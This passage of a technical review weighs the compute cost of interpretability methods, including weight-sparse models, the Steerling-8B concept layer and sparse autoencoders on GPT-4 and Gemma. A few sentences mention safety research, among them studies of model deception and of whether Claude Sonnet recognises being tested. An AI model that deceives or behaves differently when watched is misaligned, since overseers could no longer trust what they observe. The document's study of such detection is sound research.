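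The team does not present the method as a way to build commercial models. The paper says that sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities" and that training an interpretable frontier model this way will be infeasible. In a short summary of the work, Gao and colleagues say they mainly hope for a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could help researchers develop a general theory of how such models work. A later note by a team member, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, says that weight sparsity comes "at a terrible cost" and that the team puts up with having to train a new model because the circuits come out so clean.

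#### Bridges to dense models

Their fallback is to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They train the sparse model alongside the dense one, and a "bridge" before every attention and feedforward layer translates the activity of one model into that of the other. They train the pair to predict text well even when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

In a preliminary test with four-layer models, the researchers found a channel in the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark. When they changed its value and sent the change across the bridge, the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on a different task worked less well.

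With bridges, customers would keep using the efficient dense model, and the developer would pay for interpretability once, by training a sparse companion. Training a companion to cover a frontier model's full range of behaviour would still be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues suggest training it only on a narrow range that matters for safety, such as deception or refusals.

### Do the circuits match what the model does?

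The 16-fold reduction in circuit size is the main evidence for the benefit of all this compute, and it depends on the pruning method. In February 2026, Jacob Drori published a replication on small models trained on simple stories, which is available as a podcast episode from LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). Drori confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits and that these look interpretable, but also found that the circuits can misrepresent the model.

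In one test, Drori used pruning to look for a circuit that follows a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when", which no sensible language model would do. Pruning found one with only about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. Matching "he" or "she" to a name, a genuine task, took about 10 nodes, so the nonsense circuit was only slightly harder to find. Pruning seems able to build a new mechanism from the model's parts as well as uncover an existing one.

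Other circuits did a real task differently from the full model. In one case, a node that responded to male names in the full model responded to female names once Drori had removed the nodes around it. In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match one of two names in a sentence. Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the names had opposite genders. The full model was also right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, but many of the pruned circuits failed almost completely on those sentences because they relied on a shortcut that the full model could not have been using.

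Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. The criticism may apply less strongly to OpenAI's own circuits. Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average values because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful.

Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged in their appendix that the circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which researchers replace supposedly irrelevant activity with values from other inputs instead of averages. They argue that using averages loses little. A researcher who replied to Drori reported similar trouble in related work, where pruning could keep the parts whose errors happened to cancel. The researcher recommended removing nodes at random or letting an adversary choose which to remove, so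 that a circuit cannot depend on one convenient combination. The 16-fold figure is uncertain until someone repeats the comparison with a method like that.

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, also from ICML 2026, provides evidence for sparse weights that doesn't involve circuits. It tests whether a person could understand a single weight across all the text a model trains on, and reports that 17–35% of nonzero weights are interpretable in two sparse models, compared with 5–9% in two dense ones.

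Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) describe the method in a longer account of this work, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They then used a language model to generate up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, each written as a short program. To test a rule, they switched the weight on only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. They accepted a rule only if it recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect in the first case and at most 25% in the second, and if it applied to no more than half of all tokens.

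The tests covered the OpenAI code model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model that researchers often use for comparison. When a rule had to hold up reliably across ten fresh samples of text, the interpretable share fell to 15% and 9.6% in the sparse models and to 1.5% and 0.4% in the dense ones. Sparse training therefore increases the interpretable share, and the increase doesn't depend on pruning. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no explanation that passes the strict test.

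### Sparse activity instead of sparse weights

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to keep the weights dense and allow only a few neurons or features to be active at a time. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 small five-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model. The models differed in the width of their feedforward layers and in the number of neurons that could be active for each token, from 8 to no limit.

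The researchers' main sparse model has 8,192 neurons per feedforward layer and activates 8 of them. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe a neuron from the passages that activated it most, then use that description to predict which new passages would activate it. Guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model scored 0.866, against 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss. A dense model of the same width scored 0.667, so extra neurons alone do not explain the gain.

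The dense model with the same loss had feedforward layers one eighth as wide as the sparse model's. Including the attention layers, the sparse model has about 5.7 times as many weights per layer, so k would be roughly that large if the hardware processes every neuron. Skipping the inactive neurons would save only some of the computation, because the model has to calculate the inputs to all 8,192 neurons before it can choose the top 8.

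The cost of additional sparsity was modest, however. Korznikov and colleagues fitted the loss with the formula

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the relative width and K is the number of active neurons. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer about 2.3 times wider brings it back down. They suggest that mixture-of-experts methods could provide this width without a proportional increase in compute, though they did not train such a model.

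In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) worked at a larger scale and measured the cost directly. Before every feedforward layer, their ParityTransformer rewrites the network's activity as a few active features from a very long list, much as a sparse autoencoder does, but the feedforward layer receives only those features and cannot use information they leave out. A learned list of this length would take up a lot of memory, so Mack and colleagues use a fixed one, in which the chip computes each feature's direction from its index number. They search the list in stages so that the model never has to score every feature.

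The ParityTransformers had about 205 million and 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 20 billion tokens each. Dense models of the same sizes reached roughly the same loss after 2.13 billion and 3.0 billion tokens, so the ParityTransformers needed 9.4 and 6.7 times as many. Each token also took 1.47 and 1.22 times as long to process in the simplest versions. Multiplying the token and time ratios gives a k of about 14 at the smaller size and 8 at the larger. The paper's estimate for 1.3 billion parameters is 8 to 14.

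This comparison is weak evidence that k falls with scale, though such a fall would be good news for frontier developers. Both ParityTransformers were trained on the same 20 billion tokens, about 98 tokens per parameter for the small model and 15 for the large one. Extra text improves a model less when it has already been trained on a great deal, and this alone could inflate the small model's overhead. The 1.3-billion-parameter dense model was trained on only 2.3 tokens per parameter, far below the usual 20. A smaller dense model trained for longer would probably have reached the same loss with less compute, which would make the true k at that size higher than 8.

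The gain in interpretability is also mixed. On three well-known circuits, researchers could change the ParityTransformer's answer by editing fewer features than with sparse autoencoders on a dense model. But its features scored lower when a language model tried to describe them, at 0.796 against 0.859 and 0.891 for two kinds of autoencoder. A developer who mainly wants readable features might do better to train a dense model and apply a sparse autoencoder afterwards.

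### Results that report no cost

Some recent work reports a k of 1 or less. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaced each feedforward layer with a huge pool of very simple neurons and a gating network that selects a few of them for each token. In the largest models, fewer than 0.1% of the feedforward parameters are active at once. The neurons have no activation function of their own, so after the gate selects them, the layer only multiplies and adds, which makes it easier to analyse.

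Schug compared this design, sgatlin, with ordinary dense feedforward layers and with two kinds of mixture of experts. The models had up to 4 billion parameters and trained with equal compute at each of four budgets, from 10^17 to 6 × 10^18 FLOPs. Sgatlin had lower perplexity than the dense designs at every budget and was competitive with the mixtures of experts. Measured in FLOPs, its k against a dense model is therefore below 1. Current chips favour dense arithmetic, so this comparison does not carry over directly to training time, as Schug notes.

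The evidence on interpretability comes from a separate four-layer model trained on TinyStories. Schug recorded which neurons the gate selected for each token and found that similar words led to similar selections. Names clustered together near pronouns, for example, and the selections for "dog" resembled those for other animals. Schug also imposed the gate's selections from one sentence on another to see whether a fact such as "the turtle was slow" would change, and found a moderate effect. These experiments show that the layers have some readable structure, but Schug did not run the same tests on a dense model, and the attention layers were no easier to interpret than before.

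Mixture-of-experts models offer a similar trade-off on a larger scale, since developers already use them to save compute. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) extended the toy models of superposition to this design. They compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions, either in one dense network or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. They found less superposition in models with more experts.

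They suggest that mixture-of-experts models may be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance", but their dense network had consistently lower loss, by about 0.03 to 0.08. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The comparison was at equal total parameters, and the mixture-of-experts models used only a fifth to a quarter of their parameters on each input, so it may overstate their disadvantage at equal compute. Still, the dense network had more superposition, so its lower loss is consistent with the compression argument.

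*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that, in actual language models, neurons inside experts are markedly less polysemantic than neurons in dense models. It proposes interpreting whole experts, arguing that each one handles a related family of inputs. These models differ from dense ones in other ways too, so the result is a correlation. A developer who already trains mixtures of experts gets the less polysemantic neurons at no extra cost. Chaudhari and colleagues list Qwen3, Mixtral and Gemini among the models with this design, but still describe mixtures of experts as poorly understood.

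There are similar reports for other parts of a network and other kinds of model. Barez and colleagues describe two projects that made attention sparse, so that each attention unit draws on only a few specific tokens. One trained its model under a constraint that kept the loss equal to a dense version's. The other fine-tuned a finished language model, and performance stayed close to the original. This fine-tuning adds a one-off cost to ordinary training, so k could stay close to 1 even for a very large model. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) reports interpretable features with no loss of performance in a model that matches images with text, but says the result needs confirming in other architectures.

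| Method | Largest model compared | How researchers judged interpretability | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with extra LayerNorm | 50 billion parameters | People looked for a rule behind each neuron's strongest activations | About 1 |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Circuit size on 20 Python tasks | 100–1,000 |
| Sparse Transformer | Five layers, children's stories | A language model predicted when neurons are active | About 6, from weight counts |
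| ParityTransformer | 1.3 billion parameters | Editing features, and tests designed for sparse autoencoders | 8–14 |
| Sgatlin | 4 billion parameters | Patterns in the gate's choices, in a separate four-layer model | Below 1 in FLOPs |

Researchers have generally given the easiest tests to the methods with the lowest k. Gao and colleagues could follow nine connections from input to output and predict a failure that nobody had seen. With sgatlin, a researcher can look up other contexts that used similar neurons, which is useful but explains much less. SoLU's extra LayerNorm illustrates the risk that a design does well on an easy test because superposition has moved to a place the test does not examine. To find out whether sgatlin or a mixture of experts really provides interpretability at a low k, researchers could apply the single-weight test of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, or a sounder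 form of pruning, to those models and to dense ones with equal loss.

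## Training experiments that route predictions through named concepts

With sparse models, researchers have to work out after training what each neuron or weight means. With a concept layer, the developer instead starts with a list of concepts, labels the training text with them and trains the model to express its internal activity in terms of the list. The rest of the network stays dense, so this approach avoids the hardware inefficiency that scattered zeros cause.

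The main example is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that Guide Labs released in February 2026. Guide Labs sells interpretable models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they cost little more than ordinary ones, and the measurements discussed here are its own.

### How the layer works

Just before a Transformer chooses a token, it holds a list of numbers called the hidden state, 4,096 of them in Steerling-8B. An output step turns these numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the technical report on the model, the concept layer comes just before the output step and rewrites the hidden state as a sum:

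hidden state = known concepts + unlabelled concepts + residual

The known concepts are 33,732 topics and styles that the company named in advance, such as state elections or Mediterranean cuisine. Each has its own direction in the 4,096-dimensional space, and the layer multiplies that direction by how strongly it detects the concept. Another 101,196 concepts work the same way, but the model learns them itself and nobody has labelled them. The residual is whatever the two sets of concepts don't capture.

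The output step only multiplies and adds, so each token's score is the sum of one contribution from each concept and one from the residual. Suppose the layer detects Mediterranean cuisine with a strength of 0.5, and at full strength the concept adds 4 points to the score for "olive". The concept then contributes 2 points, and deleting its contribution lowers the score by exactly 2.

The model has three training objectives besides predicting text: detecting the known concepts, using the unlabelled ones to reconstruct what the known ones miss, and keeping the two groups from carrying the same information. The labels apply to chunks of text, typically about 100 tokens long, so the model has to learn which tokens in a chunk express the concept.

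The residual matters most for how much performance the model loses. It equals the hidden state minus the two groups of concepts, so adding all three together always gives exactly the original hidden state. The finished model gives the same output as it would if the output step read the hidden state directly. The layer constrains the network only during training, mainly through the goal of detecting known concepts and by randomly dropping parts of the residual. The other two goals adjust only the component that handles unlabelled concepts. Because the constraint is loose, a small performance loss is more believable. A developer could skip the layer's arithmetic whenever nobody needs to explain or steer the output.

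A tighter constraint substantially reduced performance. Guide Labs trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without the residual, so that every prediction had to come from concepts. Its loss was clearly higher throughout training than that of the same model with a residual. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, it levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a residual. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's gain over guessing. The company kept the residual, partly because it didn't know how the gap would grow with scale.

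That result is hard to reconcile with an earlier claim by the company's researchers. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a layer with no residual and called its cost a "fixed tax". At all three model sizes compared, the learning curves with and without the layer almost overlapped. The later design may explain the difference. To save memory, it compresses the unlabelled concepts so that their sum can vary in only 256 directions, out of 2,304 in the model that did badly. Without a residual, the model can then represent little that the known concepts don't cover.

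Koh and colleagues introduced concept models in 2020 as classifiers that had to derive their answers entirely from labelled concepts. Later designs relaxed this requirement to recover accuracy, and in 2024 Ismail and colleagues added an unlabelled channel because no fixed list of concepts covers everything a generative model needs. Steerling-8B has both an unlabelled channel and a residual. Some of the improvement in performance since 2020 has therefore come from letting models use more information from outside the labelled concepts.

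### Is the cost a fixed offset?

To measure the concept layer's effect, Guide Labs trained four families of models on the same text. Two were autoregressive models, which predict the next token, as most language models do. The other two were diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens and can produce several at once. Only one family of each type had the concept layer. The models had between about 10 million and 5 billion parameters, not counting the layer.

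The company concludes that the layer causes a "small, fixed per-backbone offset", where the backbone is the network below the layer, and says this holds across three orders of magnitude of compute. However, the sweep covers only a 50-fold range, from about 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. The ordinary models stop at about 10^20 and the models with the layer start at about 10^19, so both kinds were trained at roughly equal budgets only between those two values.

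A tenfold range is too narrow to rule out a loss gap that grows with scale, because a slightly worse exponent would separate the losses by only about 1% over that range. Each family's curve is also based on only four budgets, and every model used the same learning rate regardless of size.

The fitted curves do not show a fixed offset either:

| Model family | Loss exponent | Fitted floor of the loss |
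|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.060 | 1.857 |
| Autoregressive with concept layer | 0.070 | 1.193 |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 2.658 |
| Diffusion with concept layer | 0.072 | 1.942 |

If adding a concept layer changes the exponent, the compute multiplier k changes with scale. With exponents of 0.060 and 0.070, k falls by about 28% for every tenfold increase in compute. If k were 1.5 at 10^20 FLOPs, it would be below 0.8 at 10^22 and about 0.2 at 10^26, so a frontier developer could save four fifths of its compute by adding the layer. The company does not claim any such saving, and it describes the slopes as the same on its website.

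The fitted floors have a similar problem. Both autoregressive families trained on the same text and used the same measure of loss, so they should have the same floor, but the estimates differ and at least one must be wrong. Random error probably doesn't explain the difference, because the 90% intervals don't overlap. They run from 1.52 to 1.93 without the layer and from 0.61 to 1.36 with it.

Guide Labs gives the probable reason. In the smallest models, the concept layer is larger than the rest of the network and mostly wasted, which raises their loss. As the models grow, this waste shrinks and the loss falls unusually fast. A curve fitted to these points is too steep, and if it includes a floor, the floor is too low. Guide Labs uses this to explain the exponents, but it also applies to the offset, because the same small models are part of the evidence that the offset is fixed.

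The estimates of the best model size at each budget are also inconsistent. Adding the layer raises the exponent for size from 0.528 to 0.621 in autoregressive models but lowers it from 0.632 to 0.503 in diffusion models. An appendix gives the last figure as 0.503 in its table but 0.686 in its text.

### What the layer adds in compute

The layer's size is easier to establish than its effect on loss. It makes up 89% of all parameters when the backbone has about 10 million parameters, and about 4% in Steerling-8B. Guide Labs projects less than 1% at frontier scale. The share falls because the layer grows in proportion to the network's width, while the backbone grows with the square of the width and with the number of layers.

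Compute per token shows a similar trend. The last column below is an estimate based on the company's FLOP formula and published model dimensions. The company does not report this figure.

| Size of backbone | Layer's share of all parameters | Extra training compute per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 89% | 190% |
| 400 million | 26% | 19% |
| 800 million | 18% | 14% |
| 3 billion | 7% | 6% |
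| 8 billion | 4% | 3.5% |

At 10^20 FLOPs, the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a model of about 900 million parameters. If the layer did not change how useful each training token is, k would be about 1.14 at that budget and about 1.04 for Steerling-8B.

The figures of 1.14 and 1.04 are best read as the extra compute from arithmetic alone, and any gap in loss per token would add to it. Guide Labs plots the losses near 10^20 FLOPs but doesn't give their values, so the gap can't be converted precisely into k. A small gap is easy to overlook on the plots' logarithmic scale, but with an exponent of 0.060, a gap of 3% would mean a k of 1.64.

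The comparison also leaves out the choice of backbone. Guide Labs built Steerling-8B as a diffusion model partly for interpretability. Diffusion models are trained on masked tokens, so researchers can mask a word in the prompt and measure how the output changes without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. If diffusion models need more compute than autoregressive ones, some of the extra compute also goes toward interpretability. The sweep cannot measure this extra compute because the company calculates loss differently for the two types.

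### Steerling-8B and its peers

Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10^22 FLOPs to train, about 250 times the largest budget in the sweep. A frontier-scale run of 10^26 FLOPs would still be about 1,300 times larger.

The company's curve for diffusion models with the layer predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. Guide Labs presents this as a successful forecast, but on its own curve a model should reach 2.72 with roughly a third of the compute that Steerling-8B used. (This rough estimate assumes that the fitted floor of 1.942 is correct.) One innocent explanation is that the curve assumes the best model size for each compute budget, while Steerling-8B trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, far more than is optimal for the lowest loss. Even a correct forecast would show only that the loss of models with the layer is predictable, not how an ordinary model would have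 done.

That would have required Guide Labs to train the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same text without the layer. Pretraining Steerling-8B took 320 Nvidia A100 chips about 21 days, or 161,000 GPU-hours, and training the second model would have taken nearly as much compute. The company instead compares Steerling-8B with other developers' open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute, and reports that it scores within about 10% of their average. The right-hand column below shows the averages recalculated without GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

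| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average of seven tests | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | About 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | About 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | About 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | About 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | About 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | About 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, where its score rose from 14% to 44% in a final stage of training with extra mathematics and code. The lead therefore probably reflects the choice of training text. LLaDA, the only other diffusion model in the table, scores 10 points higher with about twice the compute.

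None of these gaps measures how much the concept layer lowers performance, because the models also differ in their training text, their architecture and the care their developers took over each stage. Guide Labs chose its main web text because it gave the best results among public collections of about a trillion tokens. Better text can hide a loss caused by the layer, and mistakes elsewhere in training can exaggerate it. The comparison does show that a model with a concept layer can be useful at this size, which nobody had shown before.

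### Labelling a trillion tokens

Labeling training text with concepts is extra work that an ordinary developer doesn't have to do. Guide Labs built a system called Atlas to do it. Atlas divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks and used Mistral-Small, an open language model with 24 billion parameters, to describe each chunk with short tags. This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. A clustering program sorted these into 80,000 groups. The company then removed about 17,000 incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, which left nearly 34,000 concepts.

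Mistral-Small would have been too slow and expensive to run on the whole training set, so the company used part of the tagged sample to train a much smaller annotator, with 0.6 billion parameters. The annotator then labelled about 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

Guide Labs doesn't report what this cost, but the compute can be estimated. Running a model takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token, so the annotator's pass over the text took roughly 1.8 × 10^21 FLOPs, or 2.4% of Steerling-8B's training compute. If Mistral-Small handled 1,000 tokens per chunk, including its instructions and answers, the tagging took another 2.1 × 10^21 FLOPs. With the layer's own arithmetic included, the identifiable extra compute is a little under 10% of the training run's. This estimate excludes failed attempts, staff time and any loss of ability in the model.

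Making the concept list and labelling the text should also matter less for larger models. Developers can reuse a finished list for many models. Labelling more text takes more compute, but an annotator of fixed size uses the same compute per token however large the model is. For a 100-billion-parameter model, running the annotator would add only about 0.2% to the training compute. A frontier developer might want a better annotator, however. On text that the annotator wasn't trained on, its labels received an average relevance rating of 2.94 out of 5 from a language model, where 3 means moderately present.

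### What went wrong in training

Steerling-8B finished pretraining with several faults that Guide Labs had not seen in its small experiments. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked near the middle of the run and then fell by about a quarter. The company blames the masking schedule, which hid more and more of the text until the model had too little context to learn from. This schedule had looked slightly better than the alternative in tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

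In the last third of the run, the known and unlabelled concepts also began to carry overlapping information, which makes it harder to tell which of them is responsible for an output. Researchers could not reliably steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its internal activity. About a third of the concepts they tested never became active, no matter how strongly they steered. The model had not been trained with this kind of intervention.

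The company fixed much of this in a further stage of training on 150 billion tokens, an eighth as many as in pretraining. MMLU rose from 30% to 46%, and the overlap between the two groups of concepts fell by 19%. Interpretability accounts for only part of this extra training, because other developers also finish with a stage on high-quality text, and one of the faults was a shortage of mathematics and code. The training for steering used about 1.6 billion tokens in total and had almost no effect on ordinary test scores in a trial run.

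The delay and the repairs are probably typical of a first attempt, and a second team could avoid most of them. But if experiments at 1.5 billion parameters did not reveal these faults at 8 billion, a sweep over the same small sizes could also miss a drawback that appears only in larger models.

### How much the layer explains

The layer explains only the last step of the computation. The 32 ordinary layers below it determine how strongly each concept is active, and they are as opaque as those in any other model. When a user asked Steerling-8B whether to put all their savings into one stock, the concepts that contributed most to part of its answer included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets", followed by "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address". These concepts show what the answer is about, but not how the model arrived at its advice or whether it evaluated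 alternatives. Guide Labs accepts that the model as a whole is not transparent.

About 88% of the weight behind Steerling-8B's outputs comes from concepts, and the other 12% bypasses them through the residual. The 88% includes the unlabelled concepts, which are three quarters of the total. It also counts the size of each group's total contribution regardless of sign, so it stays high even when the known concepts raise a token's score and the unlabelled ones lower it. Guide Labs' February announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several standard tests. This is good evidence that performance on those tests depends mainly on concepts, though rare behaviour could still depend on the residual.

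A forum post with the same title, *Steerling-8B*, raises the more basic concern that training a model to match concept labels might make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The arithmetic of the output step partly answers this, because a concept's contribution does change the scores. But it doesn't guarantee that the concept matches its name. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender, which would make the explanation misleading even though the numbers were correct.

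The company mainly checks a concept's meaning by listing the tokens it promotes most and having a language model rate how well they fit the concept's name. Steerling-8B scored 3.77 out of 5. People also judged a sample of the concept names and, on average, preferred them to names written by other people. But they were matching names to words from the labelled text, so this tested the list of names and not the model.

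Guide Labs says that interpretability improves as models grow, and its measurements mostly support this. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models detect and separate concepts better, and that more training text brings the concepts closer to their names. But three of the four measures closely follow the extra training goals, so the finding is largely that bigger models do better at what they are trained to do. Two of these measures also got worse late in Steerling-8B's pretraining. None of the measures applies to a model without the concept layer, so they cannot show whether the underlying network is becoming easier or harder to understand.

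Control may be the most useful feature for safety. *Alignment Without Retraining* (Guide Labs, 2026) traces harmful outputs, such as instructions for making explosives, to the concepts behind them and suppresses those concepts while the model is running. Guide Labs' general tests of steering had less impressive results. The final model scored 1.15 overall when researchers steered it, on a scale from 0 to 2 that covered both expressing a concept and writing well. An earlier version had scored 1.16 when they just described the concept in the prompt.

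The list of concepts was not designed mainly for safety either. Of its 33,732 entries, 33,606 describe a text's content, and the company considers only 8 relevant to alignment. A developer worried about deception would need concepts for what the model is trying to do, and annotators who could recognise those concepts in ordinary text.

A longer list of concepts would also add more overhead. The updated version of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), published in August, makes clear that the projection of under 1% at the frontier assumes the present design. Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts. With a million known concepts, the part of Steerling-8B's layer that handles them would need about 8.2 billion weights, more than the entire present model has. Guide Labs could compress this part, as it already does for unlabelled concepts,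 but when it tried this in a small test, the share of the output that came from concepts fell from about 90% to 80%.

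## What interpreting a model after training costs its developer

Sparse weights and concept layers are part of the product, so customers are affected if they make the model worse. Post-hoc interpretation leaves the product unchanged. Its cost falls on the research budget, and the developer can expand, cut or cancel the work without affecting the release date. This is probably the main reason OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all studied their models this way.

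### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder decodes one place in a network. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, built one for a layer five sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4. They ran the model on ordinary text and collected the list of numbers, x, that describes the layer's activity at each token. The autoencoder then calculates

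z = TopK(W_enc × (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec × z + b

The matrix W_enc gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps a fixed number of the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The autoencoder multiplies the directions of the active features by their scores and adds them up, which gives x̂, its reconstruction of x. (The offset b is the same for every token.) Training adjusts the matrices to minimize the squared difference between x and x̂. The features come without labels, so researchers have to work out afterward what each one means from the text that activates it.

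The GPT-4 autoencoder had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens. Some of the compute is wasted because features can stop activating during training. In the team's tests without countermeasures, up to 90% of features stopped activating, compared with 7% in the final autoencoder. Another team's earlier autoencoder had 34 million features, of which only 12 million were still active at the end of training.

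### What the features miss

The autoencoder's reconstruction of a layer's activity is never exact. To measure the effect of these errors, Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place of the layer's own activity. The loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. A developer who served only what the features capture would therefore face a compute multiplier k of about 10.

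The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the layer's activity to zero. Setting a whole layer to zero is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

A k of 10 is within the range of 8 to 14 estimated for the ParityTransformer, which forces its feedforward layers to use only a few active features. However, the GPT-4 figure comes from replacing a single layer, and the errors would presumably add up if the researchers replaced every layer. The figure is better understood as a measure of how much the explanation leaves out than as a loss of performance for customers, because GPT-4 itself didn't change. The missing activity accounted for the difference between GPT-4 and a model with a tenth of its training compute, and a dangerous behaviour could depend on that activity.

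Researchers have since developed replacements that cover more of the computation. A transcoder reproduces what a feedforward layer does to its input, so researchers can trace how one feature leads to another. A cross-layer transcoder does this for many layers together. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied Anthropic's version of this circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model in commercial use.

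McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of transcoder on Google's Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2*. The cross-layer kind needed fewer features to account for a given share of a prediction. McDougall and colleagues measure the damage from substitution as an increase in loss rather than as lost pretraining compute, so their results can't be compared directly with the 10% figure. They also note that researchers haven't agreed on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality.

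Cross-layer transcoders give better coverage, but their number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers, because features in each layer can contribute to every later one. Compute would grow in the same way, but software that skips inactive features keeps its growth roughly linear. Even so, McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

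Ordinary autoencoders also become harder to train as models grow. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed autoencoders with more features to reach the same accuracy, and that adding features improved accuracy more slowly. The number of tokens needed to finish training an autoencoder on GPT-4 grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. If compute per token grows in proportion to n, doubling the number of features roughly triples the total compute, since 2^1.65 is about 3.

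### Compute and storage for a full set

To follow a computation through a whole network, researchers need autoencoders for every layer. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released such a set, *Gemma Scope*, for Google's open Gemma 2 models.

Training a single autoencoder takes little compute. One with about 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so training it on 8 billion tokens would take about 24 hours. But the main release contains more than 400 autoencoders, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. The whole project used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3.

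GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOPs to train, so Gemma Scope took at least 6 × 10^22, nearly as much as Steerling-8B's training run. A more useful comparison is with the two Gemma 2 models that Gemma Scope covers in full. Google trained these models, which have about 9 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, on roughly 8 trillion and 2 trillion tokens respectively. By the usual formula, that took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOPs. Gemma Scope therefore added roughly 14% to their training compute, equivalent to a k of 1.14. A developer who needed only one level of sparsity might use about a fifth of that extra compute.

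The project also saved about 20 pebibytes of model activity in total. The activity from 8 billion tokens at one place in the 9-billion-parameter model fills about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues could have regenerated the activity whenever they needed it, but they calculated that storing it for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating it once more. Storing it also let them retrain autoencoders with new settings. According to *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the successor, the second set of autoencoders needed about five times as much storage.

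| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2: every layer at 2.6 and 9 billion parameters, three layers at 27 billion | Gemma 3: every layer at five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters |
| Stored data | About 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) | About 110 petabytes |
| Weights trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |

Collecting a frontier model's activity should take little compute compared with pretraining the model. Running a model on a token takes about a third as much compute as training it on that token, so running it on 40 billion tokens for an autoencoder takes as much compute as pretraining it on about 13 billion. If the developer pretrained the model on 10 trillion tokens, that is 0.13% of the pretraining compute. The cost of training the autoencoders is harder to predict, because nobody knows how many features they would need for a frontier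 model.

### The move to simpler tools

By the time Google DeepMind released the second set, its interpretability team had deprioritised fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, though it hoped other researchers would find these ones useful (*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*). In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that the team no longer aims for a complete understanding of models and prefers work that it can test against a concrete safety goal. One of Nanda's examples is Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, in which simple steering was more effective than more complex methods.

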